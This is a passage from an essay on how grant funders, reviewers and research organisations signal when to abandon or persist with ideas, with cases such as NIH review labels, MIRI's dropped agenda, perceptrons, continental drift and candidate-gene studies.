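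Hiding the verdict can also backfire. One editor in Berk and colleagues' article received a report that called a paper "pathbreaking", but the same referee recommended rejection in a private letter. The editor rejected the paper, and the furious author appealed, quoting the report. ACL Rolling Review lets authors complain about rude reviews. It also lets them complain about a reviewer who calls work "not novel" without citing any earlier work, even if the review is polite.

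The objection has more force when the reviewer is wrong. A newcomer is less likely to challenge a senior researcher, and may abandon a good idea because of a mistake the reviewer stated confidently. Softer wording wouldn't help much, since the newcomer would still have no way to find the mistake. The reviewer should explain the reasoning behind the verdict, admit any doubts about it, and say what result or counterargument would change the verdict.

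## What funders tell applicants and when they stop projects

Research funders seldom tell applicants whether to give up an idea. They decide which applications to fund, and they can reject one because the idea is bad, the plan is weak, or the money ran out. The applicant usually has to work out the reason from a score or category and a few pages of comments.

### What NIH's labels mean

At NIH, three reviewers write critiques of each application and give it preliminary scores. A panel then discusses the applications with the best scores, and every voting member gives each one a final score. Panels used to discuss about half the applications. NIH (2025) cut this share to about a third in November 2025, after a lapse in government funding left it with a backlog. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) keeps the change for the January 2027 round, in which NIH expects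 to break its record of 33,640 applications.

| Position | NIH's label | What the applicant receives |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | Discussed | Three critiques, an overall score, and a short note on how far the panel agreed and why |
| Middle third | Competitive but not discussed | Three critiques, but no overall score |
| Bottom third | Not competitive and not discussed | Three critiques, but no overall score |

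According to NIH's *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026), applications given this middle label have merit, and staff may still recommend them for funding. NIH suggests that applicants ask staff how likely funding is and whether to resubmit.

An application in the middle third probably has a small chance of funding. The pseudonymous blogger DrugMonkey (2026), in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, reports that overall success rates fell from about 20% to about 13% in the 2025 fiscal year. If a tenth of the awards went to the middle third, an application there would have about a 4% chance. Even an excellent score doesn't guarantee a grant, because money is so short. NIH used to fund nearly everything ranked in roughly the top 9%, but that cutoff has fallen to 4%. An applicant who just misses it has learned that the panel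 liked the idea but NIH couldn't afford it.

NIH may soon tell applicants less. Its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (August 2026) proposed replacing the reported score with one of three categories: "most competitive" for the top 25%, "competitive" for the next 25%, and "not discussed" for the rest. Panels would still score applications, but neither applicants nor NIH staff would see the final score. The meaning of "competitive" would also change. An application ranked 60th out of 100 is competitive today but would be labeled "not discussed" under the proposal.

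NIH argues that scores distinguish imperfectly between applications, and that people would pay more attention to the written comments without them. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (2026) disagrees, noting that the final score is the only output that captures every panel member's vote after discussion. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) expects that, without scores, some applicants will resubmit needlessly and others will abandon good projects. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, objects that "competitive" would cover both applications that narrowly missed funding and those that need a fundamental redesign.

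Evidence that reviewers are poor at ranking good applications supports NIH's first point. But categories don't remove the noise, since a small difference in score can still move an application into another category. NIH could report the score with an uncertainty range. Even then, applicants would learn only how the panel ranked their application, and would need the comments to find out whether it needs a redesign.

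Whatever label an application receives, NIH never formally bars the idea from future submission. Under NIH's *Submission Policies*, applicants may resubmit a rejected application once, within 37 months. If that fails, they may submit the same idea as a new application without changing the science. However, NIH won't review two heavily overlapping applications at the same time.

### When a low grade brings a ban

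The European Research Council (ERC) makes some rejected applicants wait before reapplying. It judges proposals in two steps. Those that fail the first step get a B if they are of high quality but not good enough to go further, or a C if their quality is insufficient.

Under rules the ERC (2026) set out in April, researchers can't apply for its main individual grants in 2027 if they received a C at the first step in 2025 or 2026, or a B in 2026. A B therefore keeps them from applying for one year and a C for two. Two weeks earlier, the ERC had announced tighter limits, which it said would reduce pressure on the evaluation system, but it dropped most of them after researchers objected. It kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants, which fund small groups, so a recent B or C in an individual competition now prevents researchers from applying for those too.

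These bans apply to the person, so a researcher with a C can't submit a different idea either. They mainly save reviewers' time. The grade is some evidence about the proposal, but the length of the wait adds no further evidence. A researcher who thinks the flaw is fixable can use the time to run the missing experiment or look for another funder.

A small Australian funder came closer to telling applicants what to do next. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* (Barnett, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheme for health services research in which reviewers marked each 1,200-word proposal "reject", "revise" or "accept for interview". All applicants marked "reject" or "revise" received written feedback with suggested improvements. When applicants resubmitted, the committee checked whether they had used the feedback. In 2013, 23 of the 65 eligible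 proposals were resubmissions.

But the funder encouraged all unsuccessful applicants, including those whose proposals were marked "reject", to improve their proposals and try again. An applicant with a hopeless idea could therefore think it was worth resubmitting. The scheme would have been clearer if "reject" had meant "please don't send us this idea again unless the following has changed".

### What happened to people who tried again

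The best evidence on resubmission comes from *Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications* (Doyle, Baiocchi and Kiernan, 2021). It covers 11,808 untenured staff at American medical schools whose first application for an R01, NIH's standard grant for a major project, failed between 2000 and 2014. All of them later applied to NIH again, some by resubmitting the original application and others by sending only new ones.

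| | Discussed by the panel | Not discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 4,789 | 7,019 |
| Resubmitted the original application | 81% | 41% |
| Odds ratio for winning any R01 within three years | 4.17 | 2.81 |
| Odds ratio within five years | 3.33 | 2.47 |
| Rough chance within three years if they resubmitted | 67% | 46% |
| Rough chance within three years if they sent only new applications | 33% | 23% |

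The odds ratios compare resubmitters with people who sent only new applications. The last two rows give approximate probabilities from the study's model, which show that resubmitters were about twice as likely to succeed, even though the odds ratio is 4.17.

A simple comparison would have been unfair because people resubmitted their better applications. Among discussed applications, 28.5% of those resubmitted had been in the best of four percentile bands, compared with 10.1% of those replaced with something new. Doyle and colleagues therefore matched applicants who had similar scores, publications, institutions and other characteristics, and compared resubmitters with non-resubmitters within each matched set.

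Matching can only account for what the researchers measured, and they didn't have the reviewers' comments or the advice applicants got from mentors and NIH staff. If people resubmitted when the comments described fixable flaws and moved on when the flaws looked fatal, resubmitters would have done better even if resubmitting had no effect. This is a bigger worry for the applications that panels didn't discuss, because they had no overall scores the researchers could use to separate near misses from hopeless cases.

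Doyle and colleagues calculated that a hidden difference could explain their results only if it more than doubled the odds of resubmitting and also predicted later success almost perfectly. An encouraging review could easily raise the odds of resubmitting that much, but given the evidence on reviewers' foresight, it is unlikely to predict success that well. Self-selection therefore probably accounts for some of the apparent benefit, but not all of it.

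Two other features of the comparison favour resubmission. Anyone who sent in both a resubmission and new applications counted as a resubmitter, so that group may have made more attempts. The other applicants could have applied for any NIH grant, including small ones, but only an R01 counted as success, so some of them may have won the grant they applied for and still been counted as failures.

The study also leaves out everyone who never applied to NIH again. The 81% and 41% are shares of those who did apply again, so the shares of all rejected applicants who resubmitted must be lower. Nobody knows how the people who didn't reapply would have done. They may have had worse ideas or only less encouragement.

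### How often the original idea won

Doyle and colleagues report how often applicants eventually won funding for their original application, which may matter more to an applicant deciding whether to persist with one idea. The rate was 53.8% for applicants whose proposals the panel had discussed and 27.3% for those whose proposals it had not. Doyle and colleagues don't say whether these are percentages of all applicants or only of those who resubmitted.

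The second reading is more plausible. If 27.3% of all 7,019 applicants in the "not discussed" group had won, that would be 1,916 people. Only the 2,885 who resubmitted could win with the original application, so about 66% of them would have had to succeed. But the study's model implies that only about 54% of them won an R01 of any kind within five years.

| | Discussed | Not discussed |
|---|---|---|
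| Resubmitters who won with the original application | 53.8% | 27.3% |
| The same winners as a share of all applicants in the study | 44% | 11% |

On this reading, about one in four resubmissions succeeded even when the panel hadn't thought the first version worth discussing. A "not discussed" result was a bad sign, but it didn't mean the idea was a dead end.

Today's applicants should expect worse odds, because NIH funds a smaller share of applications. The label has also changed. Panels in the study discussed about half the applications, so they would probably have discussed and scored the better half of today's "competitive but not discussed" group. Doyle and colleagues warn against concluding that everyone should resubmit. A grant also doesn't show that an idea is right. A funded lie detector could still fail its test, so 27.3% can't be used as p in the rule for continuing a project.

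### Comments that make people persist

Applicants have to decide what to do mainly from the written comments, and many don't find them very helpful. Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2021), in *Grant Review Feedback*, surveyed biomedical scientists about the reviews of their latest application. Of the 634 who had received feedback, 38% called it mostly or very useful. Fewer rated it that highly for improving future submissions (35%) or for informing their future research in the area (26%).

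Only 9.4% of the scientists who got the survey answered it, and those who did may have had unusually strong opinions. Applicants who had recently won funding also judged their reviews more favourably, so part of the dissatisfaction may be disappointment. Still, the lowest figure is for help in deciding what to work on, which is the use that matters most here. Reviewers apparently gave applicants more help with their next application.

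For *Targeted, actionable and fair* (2023), Derrick, Zimmermann and colleagues interviewed 19 early-career researchers whose applications to the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, had failed, and analysed 81 reviewer comments on 27 applications. Researchers tended to read comments as a signal to persist if they were specific about what to change, if the change was possible within about a year, and if the reviewer's expectations suited the applicant's career stage.

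One reviewer wrote that with more care, a project "could become a fundable proposition". Derrick and colleagues classed this comment as unactionable, despite its encouraging tone, because the reviewer didn't say how to make the project fundable. Other reviewers asked for a different host institution or a longer list of publications. One interviewee said they couldn't publish ten more good articles in a year. Researchers who took such comments as a signal to stop sometimes changed topic or applied for something smaller, and three left academia.

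People recalled their reasons sometimes years after the decision, so their accounts can't show that the comments caused it. But the accounts suggest that researchers may drop an idea because of a comment that isn't about the idea, such as "You need a senior collaborator".

The study's standard for good feedback also has a drawback. Derrick and colleagues class a demand for a major redesign as unactionable because the applicant couldn't finish it in a year, but some projects do need a major redesign or should stop. A reviewer who mentions only what the applicant can fix by the next deadline will encourage people to persist with fatally flawed ideas. It would be better to name the fatal flaw and then suggest something useful the applicant could do instead, as the reviewer of the proposed guarantee did.

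### How one low score affects the others

Panel members influence each other, so comments from several reviewers may not be independent evidence. Coveney, Herbert and colleagues (2017) interviewed Australian panel members about this in *'Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?'*. One said that "it just takes one little whiff of a hint that there's something wrong" for a score to fall, even if the problem isn't major. Others said that a lukewarm introduction by the member presenting a proposal could ruin its chances.

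Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested how seeing other people's scores affects evaluators in two real grant competitions at an American medical school. The 369 evaluators scored 97 proposals on scales of 1 to 8 or 1 to 9. After scoring a proposal, most of them saw a range of scores that seemed to come from other experts, and could then change their own. The researchers had made up those scores, so they contained no information about the proposal.

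Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points relative to evaluators who saw similar scores. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. Lane and colleagues concluded that bad news influences evaluators more than good news does, which would push panels towards proposals with few weaknesses and away from risky ones with great strengths.

The design may account for part of the gap. Evaluators who had given a very high score could see lower scores but not higher ones, and those who had given a very low score could see only higher ones. For scores in the middle of the scale, where evaluators could see either, the changes were 0.63 down and 0.56 up. That difference could easily be due to chance, although it grew to 0.66 against 0.50 when the researchers compared only evaluators who had given the same original score. The experiments show clearly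 that reviewers follow each other, but give weaker evidence that they follow lower scores more readily than higher ones.

In the second experiment, the evaluators also explained their decisions. Among those who saw lower scores, 85% of the comments were about the proposal itself, such as its impact or methods, compared with 74% among those who saw higher scores and 62% among those who saw similar ones. Some evaluators admitted that they had missed weaknesses the first time. Those weaknesses may well have been real, but the evaluators looked for them because they had been shown made-up scores.

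If ordinary panels work the same way, an applicant should ask whether each objection would be serious if only one reviewer had made it. Funders can help by collecting each reviewer's score and comments before the reviewers see one another's, and by sending applicants those first versions too.

### Why alignment funders often give no reasons

Applicants for alignment funding often get less feedback. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that has supported many individual alignment researchers, has published reports explaining grants it made, but not similar ones for applications it turned down. Rejected applicants can compare their plans with successful ones but have to guess which differences led to the rejection.

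One reason for this silence is that a funder's doubts may be about the applicant and may rest on something learned in confidence, which can't go in a rejection letter. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), Linchuan Zhang, who has assessed applications for the fund, described anonymised cases in which funders had privately turned down projects that looked good from the outside, sometimes because of concerns about the people running them.

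Barnett and colleagues suspect that funders in general also fear formal complaints. Writing reasons also takes time, though their small scheme sent them to every applicant. Its reviewers spent an average of 36 minutes on each proposal before the panel met, and much of the feedback summarized what they had already written or said. A funder with thousands of applicants would find this harder, but could still write two sentences to those who narrowly missed funding.

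Funders have to judge whether particular people will spend money well. The Alignment Research Center had an easier task when it published the counterexamples that defeated entries to its contest, because it was judging written proposals and could explain nearly every decision without commenting on the entrants.

An unexplained rejection from an alignment funder is therefore weak evidence about an idea. Several rejections may not add much if the funders consulted the same advisers or had heard the same story about the applicant. The applicant can ask, "Would you consider this project if somebody else proposed it?" A "no" suggests that the funder doubts the idea, and a "yes" suggests that the applicant should look for a collaborator or build a record on something smaller. Some funders will refuse to answer because a "yes" reveals that the problem is the applicant, but asking takes little time.

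### Ending projects that have already started

A funder that is willing to change its mind later can make fewer irreversible mistakes at the start. ARPA-E, an American government agency that funds early-stage energy technology, works this way. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal records to describe how its programme directors manage projects after awarding the money. The directors set technical milestones, check progress against them, and can then revise the milestones, extend the project or end it early.

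To see what a funder could gain, suppose it starts ten projects that would each take five researcher-years, and two of them would succeed. It reviews all ten after the first year.

| Review after one year | Projects that continue | Total researcher-years | Expected successes | Researcher-years per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| Stops 75% of the failures and 10% of the successes | 3.8 | 25.2 | 1.8 | 14 |
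| Stops 75% of the projects at random | 2.5 | 20 | 0.5 | 40 |

With a good review, the funder loses a little by stopping some good projects, but it could start nearly twice as many for the same money and so take on riskier ideas. A review that is no better than chance is worse than no review, because the funder pays for the first year of many good projects and then stops them. Early stopping works only if a year's work makes the successes easier to recognise. Milestones can help if they test the core claim, but not if they mainly record whether the team has hired staff and bought equipment.

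Goldstein and Kearney describe what the agency did, but their account doesn't show how the projects it ended would have turned out. Stopping rules are generally hard to judge for this reason, because nobody can observe whether a stopped project would have succeeded.

The drug company AstraZeneca reviewed its drug projects from 2005 to 2010 and then changed the questions that teams had to answer for a project to continue. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (Cook et al., 2014) lists five things teams had to show: that they had the right biological target, that the drug would reach the right tissue, that it was safe enough, that they knew which patients it would help, and that it had commercial potential. The company also wanted a culture in which people looked for the truth about a project instead of just trying to move it forward.

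*Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (Morgan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of the company's candidate drugs that made it through the final stage of clinical trials rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The company changed much else about its research at the same time, so the new criteria may explain only part of the improvement. A success rate also doesn't count good drugs that the company never took forward. If a company dropped many bad candidates and a few good ones, its success rate would rise even though patients ended up with fewer new drugs.

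### An alignment institute gives up its main project

In alignment, the clearest public example of an organisation stopping its own work is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In December 2020, MIRI announced in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that it had made limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017 and been most excited about. Soares wrote that this work had largely failed, in the sense that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus, partly because they thought it was going too slowly to be finished before very advanced AI arrived.

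Soares thought the work might have failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory, but he didn't claim to know the cause. That leaves open whether a different team could succeed.

Outsiders couldn't investigate, because MIRI had kept most of the research private. They learned that two well-informed people had lost hope, which is some evidence against the approach, but they couldn't tell which assumption had failed. MIRI kept the work private partly because it worried that its results might speed up dangerous AI, but this meant other researchers could learn very little from the failure. DeepMind's team, by contrast, published the experiments that led it to give sparse autoencoders lower priority and said what would make it return to them.

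MIRI deserves credit for announcing the decision, because an organisation that depends on donations has a reason to describe a failed project as a change of emphasis. But MIRI made the judgment after three years of work, without having published a standard for success beforehand, so donors couldn't tell whether the work had missed a target or the leaders had changed their minds about what was enough.

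### How to write a stopping condition

A stopping condition is a result, agreed in advance, that will end or pause a project. Researchers should write it before they see any results, because a year later they will have jobs and reputations that depend on continuing. For the lie detector, it might look like this:

> We will spend no more than six weeks finding out whether the detector works on questions that most people get wrong. We will test it on 150 such questions that we haven't used in training and that we know the model gets right. If the detector gets fewer than 90 right, we will stop. If it gets 120 or more right, we will ask for money for the full project. If it gets 90 to 119 right, we will run one larger test, and continue only if the detector gets at least 70% right. The test counts only if the same code also works on ordinary questions. If it doesn't, we may fix the code and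 repeat the test once. If we have no valid result after six weeks, we will stop. A colleague who isn't on the project will decide whether the result is valid.

The condition about ordinary questions is there so that a programming mistake doesn't end a project. Allowing only one repeat is just as important, because a team that can reject any bad result as invalid never has to stop. The time limit is for projects whose teams keep expecting a result within a month but never get one.

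A team is more likely to stop by mistake when the test has fewer questions. A detector that would be right 70% of the time in the long run has less than a 1% chance of scoring below 60% on 150 questions, but about an 11% chance on 20. A team that can run only a small test should set a lower threshold for stopping, or agree to run a second test after a poor result.

If the project stops, the team should also write down what would reopen it:

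> We stopped because the detector got only 71 of the 150 questions right, although the code worked on ordinary questions. We will reopen the project if a different way of reading the model's activity gets at least 120 of the same questions right, or if our detector does so on a newer model. We have saved the questions and the code, and repeating the test takes two days, so we will try it once on each major new model. If we only get more money or another researcher, we won't reopen the project, because neither would change the reason we stopped.

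A condition for reopening a project should refer to the reason for stopping it. "We may return to this if the field makes progress" would fit any abandoned project, so nobody would know when to act on it. The team should also assign someone to check the condition, or it will have no effect once the team members have moved to other work.

Some research is too exploratory for a numerical threshold. MIRI could hardly have said in 2017 how many theorems would count as success. A team in that position can still set a date for an outside review and a question for the reviewer to ask, such as what the team can now explain or build that it couldn't a year earlier. It can also name its least certain assumption and promise to report whether it still believes it. This leaves more room for judgment, and for excuses, than a score out of 150, but an outsider can compare the answers with what the team said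 at the start.

Funders have to make it safe for researchers to report that they have met a stopping condition. If the grant ends on the day of the bad result, researchers lose their salaries by reporting it honestly and will be tempted to find it ambiguous. A funder could promise a few months' pay while they write up the failure and plan something else. In the invented example, the good review saved about 25 researcher-years across ten projects, about six of which it stopped. If each project employed one person, three months' pay for everyone on the stopped projects would use less than two of those researcher-years.

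## Research directions dropped too early or pursued too long

Researchers occasionally revive an abandoned direction and make it work, or persist with a doubtful one until a large test provides no support for it. Historians can then compare the original criticism with the outcome by asking what the objection was, whether it was correct, what it ruled out and how people understood it. A correct objection can still end a good direction if people think it rules out more than it does.

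### Ulcers and a misleading negative result

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed peptic ulcers mainly on stomach acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had looked for bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people and found none. According to the usual history, this persuaded researchers to drop the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, and hardly anyone took it up again until Warren and Marshall found *Helicobacter pylori* about 25 years later.

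Palmer's objection would have been close to fatal to the bacterial theory if it had been correct, because bacteria that can't live in the stomach are unlikely to cause ulcers there. But he used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients in 1940 and pointed out that a silver stain worked better, and Palmer cited their paper. His experiment is an extreme case of a test that even a correct theory would have failed.

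Researchers seem to have largely abandoned the bacterial theory of ulcers before Palmer tested it, at least in English-language journals, so the usual history probably blames him too much for its neglect. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed it in any detail. The string "acid" appeared in 145.

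Researchers had several reasons for dropping the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Its early supporters had blamed the wrong bacteria, and other laboratories couldn't reproduce their results. One supporter, Edward Rosenow, thought ulcers started with infections in places such as the teeth and tonsils, and advised surgeons to remove the infected tissue. Surgeons had also found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion relieved ulcers, and the Second World War had drawn attention to stress as a possible cause. The failed replications were evidence against particular bacteria, but they probably also discouraged researchers from looking for others.

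Radomski and colleagues cite Šešelja and Straßer, who argued that the bacterial theory of ulcers was still worth pursuing in the 1950s because researchers already had an answer to each of the main objections. Someone could have repeated Palmer's study, which had found no bacteria in the stomach, with a silver stain. In Greece, the doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him.

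### How a group can drop the better method

In 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman published the best-known model of premature abandonment, inspired by the usual history of ulcer research. In the model, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods. They use whichever they think works better, see how well it does, and update their beliefs. They learn about a method only when somebody uses it.

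In a simplified version, everyone knows that the old method works half the time. The new one really works 60% of the time, but nobody knows this, and the scientists start out thinking that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, their estimate of the new method's success rate is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose a group tries the new method ten times and drops it if its estimated success rate is below 0.5. With four successes the estimate is 5/12, or about 0.42, so the group goes back to the old method. But a method that works 60% of the time succeeds four times or fewer in ten trials about 17% of the time. When that happens, the group drops the better method and gets no further results that could reveal the mistake.

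The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the new method were worse but did well by chance in the first ten trials, the group would keep using it and learn from later results that it was worse. But even scientists with no prejudice against new methods will drop some good ones permanently.

Reconsidering after every trial instead of waiting for ten makes this much worse. The group then has a two in three chance of eventually dropping the better method, and will drop it at once if the first trial fails. If it commits to 100 trials before deciding, the chance of dropping the method at that point is under 2%. This is a good reason to agree on the size of a test in advance.

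### Whether scientists should talk to each other less

Zollman found that a research community can do better if its members share fewer of their results. Suppose ten groups each run ten trials of a new method. If they pool their results, they all reach the same conclusion, so unlucky results can make all of them drop the method. If they don't pool them, some groups will probably drop it, but others will carry on and produce more evidence.

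| True success rate of the new method | Chance that all ten groups drop it if they pool results | Chance that all ten drop it if they don't | Chance that at least one drops it if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 38% | Almost none | 99% |
| 60% | 1.7% | Almost none | 84% |
| 70% | Almost none | Almost none | 38% |

The last column shows the harm done when groups don't share their results. Groups that dropped the better method stay wrong until somebody tells them, so isolation helps only if results eventually spread. In Zollman's simulations, scientists who heard from only two neighbours were more likely to end up agreeing on the better method than scientists who heard from everyone, but they took longer.

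The first two columns show that isolation is worthwhile when the new method is only slightly better, because pooling evidence is then risky. If the new method is much better, the pooled evidence will nearly always show this. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found the same pattern when they reran Zollman's simulations with other settings. Zollman had assumed success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of sparse communication fell below two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger communities. With 100 scientists, full communication led to the right answer 99.1% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. Scientists who heard only from two neighbours always reached the right answer, but took an average of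 1,977 rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues also thought it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They preferred having some stubborn or curious scientists keep testing the less popular method, or requiring more data before anyone rejects a theory. Either way, everyone can learn from all the results. Zollman had found that strong initial beliefs could also protect a good method, but combining them with poor communication was harmful because the scientists might never agree.

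Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now agrees that the value of this diversity depends heavily on how hard the problem is, and that some ways of preserving it have serious drawbacks. Laboratory experiments with people support part of the theory: groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better with less information about each other. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared reduced communication with several alternatives, including stronger initial beliefs and different ways of learning. They found that reducing communication was only one way to improve accuracy, and that improving accuracy often took a lot of resources.

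What scientists tell each other also matters. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated a dispute between the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and the theory that it takes up oxygen. Half the simulated scientists measured gas and half measured changes in weight. When they shared only what they would expect to observe under each theory, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the weight group favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose oxygen. Sharing verdicts helped here because the weight group had better evidence. If the better-known group had made a mistake like Palmer's, sharing verdicts could have spread it.

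None of these models shows how often real scientists drop a good theory because they communicate too much. Radomski and colleagues point out that ulcer research, the main historical example, no longer fits if researchers had lost interest before Palmer's study. They also think a widely read mistake should attract more critics as well as more believers. Funders therefore have little reason to discourage scientists from sharing results. They have a better reason to pay someone to keep testing the unpopular method, since that person bears the burden of the search while everyone benefits from what it finds.

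### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples. The US Navy announced it to the press, as Olazaran (1991) describes in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In the demonstration, the perceptron had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and got 97 of 100 correct. It could not have told a square from a triangle of about the same size, because it compared images by how much they overlapped.

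Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured programming computers with explicit rules and symbols, set out to prove what such machines couldn't do. They published the results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. The simplest example needs only a perceptron with two inputs, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). Like a linear probe, the perceptron answers "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. Suppose it should answer "yes" when exactly one input is on. The weights must then satisfy four conditions:

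w₁ > t
w₂ > t
w₁ + w₂ ≤ t
0 ≤ t

The first two conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t. This contradicts the third condition, so no training procedure can find suitable weights. Minsky and Papert proved more general results about larger perceptrons whose first-layer units each receive input from only part of an image. For example, a perceptron can decide whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one of its first-layer units receives input from the whole image.

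The proofs were correct, and they refuted the claim that such a perceptron could learn anything it was shown. But they didn't apply to networks with more layers. Adding one unit that detects when both inputs are on, and giving it a large negative weight, solves the two-input problem. Researchers knew at the time that extra layers could represent such rules, but they lacked a good general way to train networks that had them.

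Minsky and Papert were more cautious about dismissing multilayer perceptrons than many of their readers. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the perceptron to many layers would be sterile, but they called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. In a 1996 article, Olazaran argues that people instead took Minsky and Papert's proofs to show that neural networks could make no further progress, and that this reading prevailed because the rival symbolic approach to AI was becoming established and controlled resources.

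The two sides were competing for money. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were trying to get funding for bigger machines but didn't seem to be making progress. Papert later admitted that some hostility lay behind the book, partly because he thought people were wasting funds on neural networks. These motives are a reason to check the book's broader conclusions carefully, but they don't affect whether its proofs are valid.

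*Perceptrons* was probably not solely responsible for the long decline in neural network research that followed, although many accounts say it was. Minsky recalled that people were already worried by 1965 because the machines were so limited. He had an interest in saying so, but researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had also ended their own neural network project and moved to a robot that used symbolic methods. Rosenblatt, the approach's best-known advocate, died in a boating accident in 1971.

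The shortage of computing power might have held the field back anyway. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *the perceptron controversy* argues that anyone could have built special hardware for neural networks 20 years earlier, but that this would have been unavoidably expensive. Backpropagation, a practical way to train several layers, became widely known in 1986. It works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. But according to *Neurons spike back* (2018), the spectacular results in image recognition and translation came only after 2010, when researchers had massive amounts of data and much more computing power.

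The field drew too broad a conclusion from the proofs about single-layer perceptrons, but nobody can say how many years it lost. More funding in the 1970s might have produced backpropagation ten years sooner, or many networks too small to be useful. A reviewer in 1970 could reasonably have advised against building bigger single-layer perceptrons and recommended a small grant to study how to train deeper ones.

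### Continental drift and the missing mechanism

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, to similar rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and to traces of ancient ice sheets in places that are now hot. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the pull of the Sun and Moon had moved the continents. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak to do so.

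Jeffreys's calculation was right, but it ruled out only Wegener's explanation of what moved the continents. The matching rocks and fossils still needed explaining. Scientists often have good evidence that something happened before they know the cause, as they did with the ice ages. Jeffreys also thought that the Earth was too rigid for any force to move continents through it. If he had been right about that, continental drift would have been impossible. But by the end of the 1920s the geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested that heat might cause slow currents beneath the continents, and that these could carry the continents along. He had little direct evidence for the currents, but they were a conceivable way for continents to move.

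The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), doubts that American geologists rejected the theory mainly because it lacked a mechanism. She argues that they also disliked it because it conflicted with their ideas about how to do geology. If so, answering Jeffreys wouldn't have been enough to win them over. An author can waste a lot of effort answering the stated objection when reviewers have another reason for saying no.

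The critics had good reasons not to accept the theory yet. Wegener thought measurements showed Greenland moving away from Europe by more than ten metres a year, when the real figure is a few centimetres at most. Šešelja and Erik Weber argued in 2012 that it was still rational to pursue the theory at that time, and irrational to reject it as not worth pursuing. Some geologists pursued it, including Alexander du Toit in South Africa, who collected much more evidence that South America and Africa had once been joined.

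The evidence that convinced most geologists came from the sea floor. If new rock forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward, it should record reversals of the Earth's magnetic field in matching stripes on each side. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed this in 1963, and surveys soon supported it. Nobody could have made those surveys in the 1920s, so a larger effort then might have kept more people interested without settling the question. Like neural networks, continental drift needed better equipment, and a stopping condition of five years would have ended the work before that equipment existed.

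### Genes for depression

In the 1990s and 2000s, many researchers looked for genes that affect the risk of depression by testing "candidate genes", whose function seemed relevant. A favourite was the serotonin transporter gene, since many antidepressants act on the protein it produces. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that, in a study of 847 New Zealanders, people with one version of this gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Hundreds of studies of this and other candidate genes followed.

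The warnings had started even earlier, in 2002, when Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed reported links between common gene variants and diseases of all kinds. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently. In 2011 Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed a decade of psychiatric studies that, like Caspi's, combined a candidate gene with an environmental factor. They found that 96% of the first reports were positive, but only 27% of the replication attempts.

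The objection was that small studies of unlikely hypotheses produce mostly false positives. Suppose one candidate gene in 100 really matters, a study has a 20% chance of detecting it, and a gene that doesn't matter still gives a positive result 5% of the time. The chance that a positive result is real is then:

(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.04

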